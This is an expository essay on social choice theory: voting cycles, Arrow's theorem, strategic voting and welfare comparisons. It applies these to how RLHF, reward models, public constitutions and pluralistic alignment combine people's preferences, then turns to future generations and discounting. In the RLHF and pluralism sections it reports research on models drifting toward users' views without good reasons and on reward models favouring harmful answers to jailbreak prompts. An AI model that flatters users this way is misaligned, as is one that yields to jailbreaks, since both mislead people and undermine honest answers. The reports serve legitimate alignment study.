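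In a cycle, whoever sets the order of votes can choose the winner, because the policy that enters last always wins. If the first vote is between launching now and a delay, launching now wins and then loses to never launching. If the first vote is between a delay and never launching, the delay wins and then loses to launching now. If it is between never launching and launching now, the delay wins in the end.

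Cycles may be uncommon in practice. Three voters can rank three options without ties in 216 ways, and 12 of these, about 6%, produce a cycle. The proportion grows with the number of voters and options, and if every combination of rankings were equally likely, a large electorate with many options would probably have a cycle. Real opinions are not spread so evenly, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures from that spread can make cycles much rarer.

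### Arrow's theorem

The Borda count is an alternative to pairwise voting. It gives each option points for its place in each ranking, for example three for first, two for second and one for third. In the changed example, every policy gets six points, so they tie.

Borda and Condorcet each defended a particular method. Arrow asked in 1951 what any acceptable method would have to be like, and proved that with at least three options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

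| Condition | What it requires | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule accepts any combination of individual rankings | Majority voting limited to single-peaked preferences |
| Social ordering | The group's preferences form a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle | Pairwise majority voting |
| Weak Pareto principle | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group | A ranking written into the constitution |
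| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | The Borda count |
| Non-dictatorship | No one person's strict preferences always become the group's | Rule by a king |

The king and the constitution come from *Salvaging Majority Rule* (Starr and Kravitz, 2009), a set of lecture notes on ways around the theorem. Neither way is attractive, so that leaves three conditions that someone might seriously give up.

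Relaxing the ordering condition helps less than one might expect. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if strict preferences must still be transitive but ties need not be, and Arrow's other conditions hold, every remaining rule gives each member of a fixed set of people the power to veto any strict preference of the group. If the set has only one member, the rule is a dictatorship. If A, B and C each held such a veto in the changed example, the group would have no preference between any two policies, because whichever policy was ranked higher, at least one of the three would object.

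The independence condition is more open to dispute. If B ranks never launching between a delay and launching now, that may indicate how strongly B prefers a delay to launching now, but the condition bars the rule from using this information. The Borda count does use it, and as a result, adding options to the ballot can change how it ranks the existing ones.

Political scientists and philosophers disagree about how much this matters. William Riker argued in 1982 that the theorem makes democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, an incoherent illusion. A blog post on Arrow's work, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, also concludes that there is no will of the people and that Rousseau is incoherent.

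That goes too far, because Arrow proved only that no rule can meet his conditions for every possible set of rankings. A particular set can still produce a good collective ranking, as the rankings of A, B and C did until C changed its forecast. An and Du (2026) similarly observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that guarantees in this tradition usually cover the worst case and ignore how real preferences are distributed. Rousseau also did not define the general will as the output of a rule for combining rankings. The theorem does rule out the plan of choosing one fair procedure in advance, applying it to everybody's rankings, and treating any result as humanity's ranking.

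### Voting for something you don't want

So far the groups have voted honestly. Under its original forecast, C ranked never launching first, a delay second, and launching now last. Suppose the council first votes between launching now and a delay, then puts the winner against never launching. If every group votes honestly, a delay wins both rounds. But if C votes in the first round for launching now, its last choice, then launching now beats a delay and loses to never launching, which is C's first choice.

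A could prevent this by guessing C's plan and voting for a delay in the first round, against its own favourite. The council would end up with a delay after all, but its records would show A opposing a launch it wants and C supporting one it dreads. An AI that learned people's preferences from these votes would be wrong about what two of the three groups want.

Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a rule accepts any set of rankings, always names a single winner, and allows at least three options to win, then either it is a dictatorship or someone can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Critics in the eighteenth century complained that people could manipulate the Borda count this way, and Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people.

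The theorem shows that lying can sometimes help a voter, not that people will lie or that lying will usually help. C needed to know how A and B would vote, and a citizen among millions rarely has such information. For some rules, finding the best false ranking is also computationally hard in general, though this may be less of an obstacle for voters with powerful AI systems. The theorem does not apply to yes-or-no votes, or to median schemes when preferences are single-peaked.

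### Comparing strengths of preference

Rankings don't show how much each group gains or loses. In the changed example, A and C outvote B to choose launching now over a delay, but by the groups' own estimates, A gains only 0.07 from this choice and C gains 0.16, while B loses 0.61. A utilitarian who weights the groups equally would get an average of 0.47 for launching now, 0.59 for a delay and 0.30 for never launching, and so would choose a delay. This method can't produce a cycle, because numbers have an order.

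Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider this kind of information the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem. But it has to include comparisons between people. Sen proved in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences on a separate scale is not enough, because the rule then cannot use the fact that B's loss is larger than C's gain.

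Sen took Arrow's result as a reason to collect more information. An official may be able to get only rankings from voters, but a planner judging which policy is better for society may need to know how people's welfare compares. He also showed that different kinds of welfare comparison support different rules. For example, helping the worst-off person requires only a way to tell who is worst off, not a common unit of welfare.

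Harsanyi was more confident that people can make the comparisons. He argued that they make them all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes, and that when they disagree, it is because they lack information about each other. Equal weights also follow naturally from his account of moral judgement, in which someone chooses between policies as though they had an equal chance of being anyone. This settles how much each person counts, but not how to convert one person's satisfactions into another's. Harsanyi relied on empathy and people's basic psychological similarity to do that, but two careful observers could still arrive at different conversions.

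A rough conversion between the groups' units is sometimes enough to choose a policy. In the changed example, a delay still has the highest total unless one unit for C counts for more than about 3.4 units for A or B. Scoring each group's favourite policy as 1 and its least favourite as 0 comes close to this limit. C's values span only 0.21, so the method stretches them about three times as much as the others'. A delay then beats launching now by only 1.90 to 1.76. Multiplying gains instead of adding them, as in Nash bargaining, makes the scales irrelevant, but only once everyone has accepted a baseline for measuring them.

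Giving more weight to C, the group that wants never to launch, can lead to an immediate launch. If C gets a weight of 0.7 and A and B get 0.15 each, launching now scores 0.35, a delay 0.32 and never launching 0.30. C still prefers this result to a delay, which it ranks last. Launching now wins whenever C's weight is between about 0.63 and 0.85, and never launching wins only when C's weight is higher still.

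One reason to give C such a weight might be that its members are young and have several times as much to lose. Weighting votes by stakes is right when people's interests differ, but these groups agree about what every outcome is worth. The extra weight therefore only makes the collective rely more on C's forecast, and having more to lose doesn't make anyone better at forecasting. If the groups first averaged their forecasts equally, C's larger stakes would multiply the value of all three policies by the same number, and a delay would win however large the stakes were.

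Adding up reported values also rewards exaggeration. A wants to launch now and believes that a delay would leave a 2% risk. If it claimed the risk would be 50%, the average value of a delay would fall to 0.45, and launching now would win with 0.47.

Taking the median of each policy's values gives people less scope to gain by misstating their own. The medians are 0.25 for launching now, 0.81 for a delay and 0.30 for never launching. If A pretended that a delay was worthless, the median for a delay would fall to 0.09 and never launching, the outcome A wants least, would win. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this idea into a voting system in which people grade options with words such as "good" or "poor". Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had left out voting by grades.

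Grading still requires comparisons between people, because grades are useful only if "good" means much the same to everybody. If people can have very different thresholds for each grade, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an impossibility result much like Arrow's applies again. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, examines the once popular claim that social choice requires comparing people's welfare. He considers it refuted on a narrow reading but defensible on a broader one. Grading seems to illustrate this, because it doesn't measure anyone's welfare but still requires someone to establish that different people's grades are comparable.

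### Speed and control on the same ballot

A real decision about speed would also involve other questions, such as who controls the technology. Black's result does not extend to choices with more than one dimension, even if people's preferences on each question are perfectly orderly.

Suppose three citizens must decide whether to launch now or delay, and whether companies or a public agency should have control. An engineer wants a delay and company control, and cares more about control. A doctor wants to launch now under a public agency, and cares more about speed. A farmer wants a delay and a public agency. If they vote on each question separately, delay and agency control each win two to one.

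Suppose someone then proposes the opposite package, launching now under company control. The engineer accepts it because she gets her way on control, and the doctor accepts it because he gets his way on speed. The package therefore wins two to one against a delay under the agency, which is the majority's position on both questions. But it loses to a delay under company control, which the engineer and the farmer prefer, and that option loses to a delay under the agency, which was the starting point.

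Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, partly solve this problem by showing that, under certain conditions on people's preferences and how they are distributed, no rival can win 64% of the vote against the package that the average voter likes best. The engineer and the doctor make up two-thirds of their electorate, so they could still outvote the farmer, but opinion in a large population may be distributed in a way that better fits these conditions. Like other supermajority rules, requiring 64% for any change would favour whichever package is already in place.

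Having several questions can also make majority rule easier to accept. *Complexities of Majority Voting* points out that different questions usually produce different majorities. In separate votes, the engineer loses on control but wins on speed, and the doctor does the reverse. If there were only one question, the same people could lose every time. There are therefore reasons both to keep the questions separate and to let people trade, and whoever decides between these options may also be deciding how fast the technology arrives.

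### Signs that the rule is deciding

The simplest way to check a collective decision is to apply several reasonable rules to the same opinions. The results for A, B and C follow.

| Rule | With C's original forecast | With C's changed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Delay | No winner |
| Borda count | Delay | Three-way tie |
| Most first choices | Three-way tie | Three-way tie |
| Highest average value | Delay | Delay |
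| Highest median value | Delay | Delay |
| Best value in the eyes of its harshest critic | Never | Never |

With C's original forecast, most of the rules select a delay, so someone could reasonably call it the groups' collective choice. The exceptions are counting first choices, which produces a tie, and judging each policy by its worst case, which leads to never launching, as before. With the changed forecast, a delay wins only under rules that use the size of the numbers, so the case for it depends on trusting those numbers and their common scale.

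Any rule that looks only at rankings and treats all groups and all policies alike would produce these ties. Replacing "now" with "delay", "delay" with "never" and "never" with "now" in the three changed rankings gives the same three rankings, each belonging to a different group, so such a rule cannot select one policy over the others. If a vote under such a rule still produces a winner, that winner was decided by a casting vote, the order of voting or a default.

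Another test of a rule is whether its result depends on options that nobody takes seriously. Suppose the groups use the Borda count, the three policies are tied at six points each, and someone adds a nine-year delay that everyone ranks just below the ten-year one. With four points for first place, the ten-year delay now gets 9 points, launching now gets 8 and never launching gets 7. If the new option is instead to launch next month, and everyone ranks it just below launching now, then launching now gets 9, never launching gets 8 and the ten-year delay gets 7. Whoever adds the fourth option can therefore choose the winner, even though no group has changed its ranking of the original three policies.

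Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-copies a particular danger in training language models on human ratings. The standard form of this training behaves much like a Borda count. The options are possible answers to a question, and a model can easily generate dozens of versions of one answer that differ only in wording.

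## Learning a population's values with current AI systems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a language model on human ratings, works like a vote, although its designers had one typical user in mind. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

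### From many comparisons to one reward

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to answer the question "How fast should we launch powerful AI?" and has three candidate answers: launch now, wait ten years, or never launch. Of 100 raters, 60 rank the answers in that order. The other 40 rank waiting first, never launching second and launching now last. Training then takes three steps:

1. Raters see pairs of answers and pick one from each pair. The reward model learns which answer won, but not who chose it.
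2. The reward model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. It assumes that a rater picks $y$ over $y'$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))})$, a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, and adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the data as closely as possible.
3. The developer trains the language model to earn high scores without drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{k\,r(y)}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. A larger $k$ means a stronger push toward high scores.

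The raters' choices and the best-fitting scores are as follows.

| Answer | Wins against "now" | Wins against "wait" | Wins against "never" | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Wait ten years | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** | **1.55** |
| Never launch | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Launching now beats each alternative by 60 votes to 40, but the reward model gives waiting the highest score. The model predicts that 58% of raters prefer waiting to launching now, when 60% actually prefer launching now.

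Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that in general, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average win rate, which is the Borda count on a different scale. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Slightly changing an answer's score changes the training error in proportion to the gap between its predicted and actual average win rates, so at the best fit the two rates are equal for every answer. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the answer with the highest actual average gets the highest score.

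The final step can make the chatbot choose an answer almost every time even if that answer has only a small lead. If the chatbot originally gave the three answers equally often, with $k=1$ it would recommend waiting 51% of the time and launching now 38% of the time. With $k=10$, it would recommend waiting about 95% of the time.

Many people would welcome this result, because nobody ranks waiting last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, though critics complain that it also favours bland ones. But here the result also depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons, which has little to do with what anyone wants. Suppose the developer uses a language model to generate the answers, and fewer than one in five are "never launch", with the rest split evenly between the other two. Launching now then gets the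 highest score. The raters' opinions haven't changed, but waiting is compared less often with "never launch", which it always beats.

Developers can reduce this problem by weighting each answer according to how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so that near-copies share their influence. To do this, they have to decide what makes two answers close.

Data cleaning can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the split votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. This changes the rule from the Borda count to the Copeland rule, though an engineer might well see it as removing noise. The Copeland rule ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. Launching now wins both of its contests, so it would come first.

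Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters also have the same incentive to lie as voters under the Borda count. If the 60 raters pretended to prefer never launching to waiting, the average win rate for waiting would fall to 40% and launching now would win with 60%.

Real reward models have a further defect, which arises because they score answers from shared features so that they can score answers nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second, which the Borda count never does. The model uses one set of weights to fit all the comparisons as well as possible, and it may get a unanimous comparison wrong to fit more influential ones.

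### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of welfare from reading about the grants and 20% gain 10, mentioning the grants raises average welfare by 1.2 units. But 80% of users prefer answers that don't mention the grants, so a chatbot trained on users' comparisons learns to leave them out. More ratings from the same population would only strengthen the evidence for leaving them out.

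The paper proves that no method can always use such comparisons to rank answers correctly by average welfare, even with unlimited data. It doesn't conclude that stronger preferences should always count for more, since catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much a population can lose this way by a ratio they call distortion. They divide the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve by the average utility the trained model achieves, and take the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, while a distortion of 3 means users may get only a third of what was possible.

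They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer, and assume that users make noisy choices. A number $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow utilities. With $\beta=5$, a user picks the better of two answers about 99% of the time when the utilities are 1 and 0, and 55% of the time when they differ by only 0.04.

Now suppose that about 9% of users value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 91% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.04. The minority nearly always votes for its favourite, and the majority votes against it only slightly more often than not, so every answer wins half of its comparisons. The minority's favourite gives users an average value of about 0.09 and every other answer about 0.036, but the votes don't show this difference. A developer choosing among many answers therefore has little chance of picking the best one.

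Gölz and colleagues use this kind of population to prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is about 2.5 for $\beta=5$ and close to $\beta/2$ for larger values. Their bounds for particular methods, when $\beta$ is large, are:

| Method | Free to move away from the original model | Required to stay close to it |
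|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per user | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF | at least about $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

RLHF does worst in the second column, which is closer to how developers use it. Suppose raters mostly compare answers $a$ and $b$ with a popular third answer that the original model almost never gives. The scores for $a$ and $b$ then depend mainly on how often each beats the third answer. If a tiny minority loves $b$, $b$ may win slightly more of these comparisons, although the average user gets far more from $a$. Since training can't make the third answer common, it shifts probability from $a$ to $b$. With some ways of choosing which answers to pair, the distortion has no upper limit.

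Nash learning avoids this by dropping the single scale of scores. It looks for a model whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any permitted rival. The model always gives the same answer when that answer beats every other, and picks at random among several when majorities form a cycle. For A, B and C after C changed its forecast, it would recommend launching now, delaying and never launching, each a third of the time. That might be a fair way to report a split opinion, but a government that used the method to set policy would have a one-in-three chance of launching immediately, even though delaying has the highest average value by the groups' own estimates.

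These are worst cases, so we can't infer from them how much welfare any actual chatbot loses. Halpern and colleagues also describe ways to collect better information. A single comparison from each person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell them apart, and the time people take to choose may reveal how strongly they feel.

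Another approach is to have the reward model learn how much scores vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Another model learned a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom 1% of that range. It preferred the harmful answer for 13% of jailbreaks and was only slightly less accurate on helpfulness. The developer still has to choose how cautious to be. Judging options by their lowest scores is much like deferring to each option's harshest critic, the rule under which A, B and C never launched.

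### Asking the public for principles

Some developers and researchers have asked people directly what an AI should do, instead of inferring it from ratings. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt, in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The researchers turned the rules that had support across different groups of voters into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers during training. The resulting model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and showed less social bias.

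The participants voted on general principles and left the model to apply them. Halpern and colleagues observe that writing a constitution moves the aggregation problem to the level of principles, and someone must still use discretion when those principles conflict. A, B and C could all vote for "avoid catastrophes" and "don't withhold great benefits without good reason", and a model trained on both principles would still have to decide what to say about a ten-year delay.

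The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, starts from specific policy questions. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse. The system predicted how each member would rank the drafts, chose one by a voting rule and revised it after the members criticised it. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups became less divided. But like the goals that A, B and C share, a statement that everyone endorses may not settle what to do.

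In the same year, Klingefjord and colleagues tried a method between principles and cases, collecting values together with the situations in which they apply. A chatbot interviewed about 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Other participants then judged which of two values was wiser in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements in a "moral graph", with arrows pointing from less wise values to wiser ones. Most participants considered the result fair, even when their own value was not judged wisest. The method still relies on people agreeing about which situation they are in.

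In 2025, OpenAI asked around 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible responses to contentious prompts. It compared their rankings with what its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, would recommend. The two mostly agreed. Where they did not, OpenAI changed some passages of the Model Spec and decided against other changes. Asking people to rank responses is a better test of whether principles carry over to specific cases than asking them to vote on the principles alone. But OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which disagreements should change the document, so the participants only advised the company.

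Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence. They wrote a very large set of requests that force a model to trade one accepted value against another, and leading models often responded in very different ways. When three AI models then graded responses against the same Model Spec, they agreed only moderately on which ones complied. This shows that careful readers can apply the same text differently, which agreement on the text would not have revealed. Because the requests were meant to be hard and the graders were not people, the results don't show how often ordinary requests cause such disagreements.

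In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences and written principles both leave out information about people's values. A ranking can show that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, but not why. A written principle may include a reason, but its text doesn't determine what counts as a value or how to apply it in new situations. They warn that political slogans can take over such documents, and that moderation systems following a simple rule may ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

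They propose "thick" models of value, which would represent what people care about along with the reasons and social setting that give it meaning. Such a model should be able to distinguish a wish for friendship from a habit of scrolling, though both keep people on the same website. They concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical. It might at least help the nurse and the shopkeeper in the speed-limit debate see why they weigh the same goals differently. It would do less for A, B and C, who already value every outcome the same way.

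### Combining whole policies

Another possibility is to combine people's preferences over everything an AI might do, instead of over single answers. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) consider people who share one environment but assign different rewards to what happens in it. A policy is a complete plan for what the AI does in every state of the environment. Each policy can be written as a list of the shares of time the AI spends on each action in each state. Together, the possible lists form a geometric shape called a polytope.

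The central idea is to measure how much someone likes a policy by the volume of policies that it beats. Suppose an AI divides its time between finding cures and testing safety. The possible policies form a line from all safety work to all cures. Spending 70% of the time on cures beats 70% of the line for someone who wants only cures, and 30% for someone who wants only safety work. An even split beats half the line for both. Alamdari and colleagues show that designers can use the same idea to apply approval voting, the Borda count and several other rules to an infinite set of policies.

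This requires no common unit of welfare. Multiplying one person's rewards by ten doesn't change which policies that person prefers, so the volumes stay the same. It also lets people gain on the questions they care about most by conceding others, which separate votes do not allow. However, it ignores how much each person has at stake. If the person who wants cures is dying and the other has only a mild preference for safety work, an even split still gives each the same score.

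The method has a more serious limitation for choosing how fast to develop AI. It assumes a single environment, in which everyone agrees on the likely effects of each action. A, B and C disagree about those effects, so they would have to agree on a forecast before anyone could draw the polytope.

### Keeping several answers

A chatbot may not need to give everyone the same answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews work on making models represent disagreement, and divides it by three aims. Overton pluralism means presenting the range of views that people hold. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective the user specifies. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in some population would. For example, if half of a city's residents want many more car-free streets, a distributional model would give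 that answer half the time.

For most conversations, offering several perspectives is better than ranking answers by a single score. A student who asks about euthanasia learns more from several well-argued positions than from the one with the highest average win rate. People who want religious, secular or political perspectives can have them without outvoting anyone. Developers can build such systems by training separate reward models for different groups, or by learning a small set of weights for each user.

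The designer still has to decide whose views to represent. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swapped the groups' opinions would match the overall average of 50% but be badly wrong about both groups. Dividing people into smaller groups makes such errors easier to find, but leaves fewer respondents for estimating each group's views.

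A model's answers can also represent many views overall while hiding disagreement from each user. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that RLHF encourages models to hide disagreement because raters reward agreement. If a chatbot agrees with A's supporters that the risk is 5% and with C's that it is 90%, its answers across all users will look diverse, but neither side will learn why the other disagrees. This is a problem for any collective decision that depends on people pooling their evidence first.

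They propose that a chatbot should point out the limits of a view and its conflicts with other reasonable views, and change its position only for reasons, not because a user insists. In their small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which both now have successors, shifted toward users' views and seldom gave good reasons for doing so. They acknowledge that someone has to decide what counts as a good reason, and that people may disagree about that too.

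Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object more fundamentally that an AI should aim at competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, rather than at people's combined preferences. People often reward flattery over correction, and in some places treat bribery as normal. Kazeev and Phan would apply pluralism only to choices that respect those limits. They defend these standards as what people themselves want from an AI when they think about it.

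This proposal gives useful guidance on forecasts. Kazeev and Phan would judge an AI's accuracy by testing its predictions, not by whether raters approve of them, so the AI should not tell C's supporters that safety work is hopeless just because they expect to hear it. But accuracy, honesty and lawfulness do not determine how many years of delay a given reduction in risk is worth. The paper treats the choice between contested goals as a legitimate matter of values.

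A chatbot can give each user a different answer, but all users have to live with the same pace of AI development. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences can be useful when a system must finally choose one action.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a design for that situation. It learns a small reward model for each participant, uses a selection of these models as a jury to rank the available options, and applies an explicit voting rule to choose one. Anyone can then inspect who was on the jury and how it voted, which is impossible when a single reward model is trained on everyone's ratings. Developers can also easily add new jurors as values change. Freedman illustrates why this matters by imagining an AI built in 1956 that still enforced the values of that time.

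Even when the vote is visible, its result may not be robust. In tests with simulated people from different centuries, Freedman found that both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. The main rule in those tests was instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. One advantage of this rule is that adding near-copies of an option doesn't change the result.

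Suppose such a jury has to choose a speed, and 35% of its members rank the policies as A does, 33% as B does and 32% as C did originally. Never launching is eliminated first, C's votes pass to a delay, and the delay wins with 65%. If B's share is instead 32% and C's is 33%, the delay is eliminated first and B's votes pass to never launching. Never launching then wins with 65%, even though 67% of the jury would prefer a delay to never launching. A developer who picked the jurors at random could easily get either result.

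## Weighing present against future welfare

The voters and raters so far have all been living people. Anyone who combines preferences also has to decide whether future people count and how much to discount later benefits.

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued in 2020 that before the designers of an AI meant to follow society's views can count preferences, they must settle standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Kevin Baum and Slavkovik agree that these are moral choices, not technical details. People can't settle standing by a vote, because someone would first have to decide who may vote.

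### People who cannot be asked

The choice of speed also affects who will be born. Faster progress changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different person. After a few generations, almost no one alive would have existed if progress had been slower. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem and worked out its implications in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

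Suppose fast progress would give the people of 2200 lives worth 50 on some scale, while slow progress would produce different people with lives worth 60. Most of us would say slow progress is better for the people of 2200, but it is hard to name anyone it would be better for. The people born under fast progress would have lives worth living, and under slow progress they would never have lived. The Pareto principle doesn't help, because it compares how the same people fare under two options.

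One response is to count only people who are alive now, as coherent extrapolated volition does. Only they can consent, complain or vote, and only they have a will that a method could follow. Future people then count only as far as living people care about them, which may be a good deal. But women are in much the same position in a country where only men vote, and few people today would defend that arrangement on the grounds that men love their daughters. The result also depends on the date of the count, since the people alive in 2076 will mostly be different people from those alive today.

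The person-affecting view counts slightly more people, because it includes those who will exist whatever we choose. A policy can easily change who is born, so this adds few people born after the next several decades.

Another response is to appoint proxies for future people. Wales, for example, has a Future Generations Commissioner who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but can't overrule them. A proxy can speak with some confidence for interests that any later people will have, such as clean water and a working government. The speed of progress is harder because, whether it is fast or slow, most people who would exist as a result would be glad of the speed that was chosen. A proxy therefore can't report what future people want without knowing which policy will be chosen. Someone also has to decide how many votes the proxy gets. One vote among eight billion would make no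 difference, but one vote for each future person could outvote everyone alive.

The impersonal view counts all possible lives and treats someone's date of birth as no more important than their place of birth. On this view, slow progress is better for 2200 simply because the people alive then have better lives. This deals with the non-identity problem directly, but it requires more measurement than the other approaches. When the options contain different numbers of people, the total welfare of each depends on the zero point, the level above which a life adds value, and the choice of that level can change which total is higher. Suppose one policy leads to 10 billion people with a welfare of 50 each, and another leads to 8 billion with 60 each. With the zero point at 0, the first policy has the higher total, 500 billion to 480 billion. With the zero point at 20, the second does, 320 billion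 to 300 billion.

Adding up all possible lives can also favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, very happy one. Parfit called this result the repugnant conclusion. The sum also makes people alive today a tiny minority. If humanity lasts another million years with 10 billion births a century, 100 trillion people are still to come, and the eight billion alive today are less than one ten-thousandth of the total.

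This approach also stops combining people's preferences and instead estimates the welfare of possible people. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, illustrate the difference with a nation that discovers enough oil to last for generations. A planner could add up the lifetime welfare of everyone who will ever be born there. The planner would have to disregard what today's citizens think they owe to later generations, since those opinions are not part of anyone's welfare (unless people take pleasure in expecting their descendants to do well). Alternatively, today's citizens could bargain over how much oil to leave. Millner and Heal expect real governments to take the second approach, but do not claim that this makes it right.

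### Reasons to discount

Even someone who counts future people might give their welfare less weight. With a discount rate of $r$ a year, a benefit that arrives in $t$ years is worth $1/(1+r)^t$ of the same benefit now. A benefit of 100 units in a century is worth 37 units today at a 1% rate, and less than 1 unit at 5%.

Economists often derive the rate from a formula that the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

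$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here $g$ is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and $\eta$ measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. If $\eta$ is 2, an extra unit is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. With growth of 2% a year, the second term, $\eta g$, is 4%. This term is a reason to discount money, because our descendants may be richer than we are. The first term, $\delta$, is pure time preference, the rate at which welfare itself counts for less just because it comes later.

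The second term depends heavily on the forecast. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives a version of the formula that allows for a rare disaster. Suppose there is no pure time preference, $\eta$ is 2, and consumption normally grows by 2% a year, but each year brings a 1% chance of losing half of it. The rate then falls from 4% to about 0.9%, because a future benefit might reach people who badly need it. A risk of extinction raises the rate, because a future benefit might reach nobody. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, a benefit a century from now has about a 90% chance of reaching anybody.

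When we compare welfare instead of money, the second term drops out and the dispute is about $\delta$. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that when people live can't affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view, though uncertainty about whether a benefit will reach them can. Ramsey agreed, and attributed pure time preference to weakness of imagination. He was less strict in a 1925 talk to friends, where he said that the end of the world was a long way off and that its present value, at compound discount, was almost nothing.

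In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans proved that a continuous ranking of endless futures must discount at a constant rate if it meets a few conditions. The most important is stationarity, which means that postponing two options by the same period never changes which one is better. The result shows that someone who refuses to discount will have trouble ranking endless futures, though it gives no reason to think that later people matter less. A gain of 1 unit a year for ever is worth 100 units today at a discount rate of 1%, and 20 units at 5%. At a rate of zero its value is infinite, so it would justify any finite sacrifice by people alive now, however small the yearly gain.

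Some philosophers have also considered whether partiality could justify pure time preference. Most people think they may favour their own children over strangers, and our ties to later people weaken with each generation. This might justify a parent's savings plan, but it is less clear that it could justify a discount rate for a collective that is supposed to include those later people.

### What experts recommend

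If philosophers can't settle the discount rate, a government might take it from the market or ask economists. Millner and Heal (2021) review the market-based and ethical approaches in *Choosing the Future* and find both open to criticism. Market interest rates come from trades among people who are alive and have money. Millner, in *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, also cites the view that no safe asset lasts long enough to set a rate for horizons beyond 20 or 30 years.

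In 2001, the economist Martin Weitzman asked a large sample of his colleagues which discount rate to use to evaluate climate policy, but didn't ask for their reasons. Drupp and his co-authors therefore surveyed academics who had published on discounting, and asked them separately about growth, pure time preference, $\eta$, interest rates and the overall rate for long-term public projects.

| | Weitzman (2001) | Drupp and colleagues |
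|---|---|---|
| Sample | Over 2,000 economists | Over 200 experts on discounting |
| Median rate | 3% | 2% |
| Mean rate | 4% | 2.3% |
| Range | −3% to 27% | 0% to 10% |

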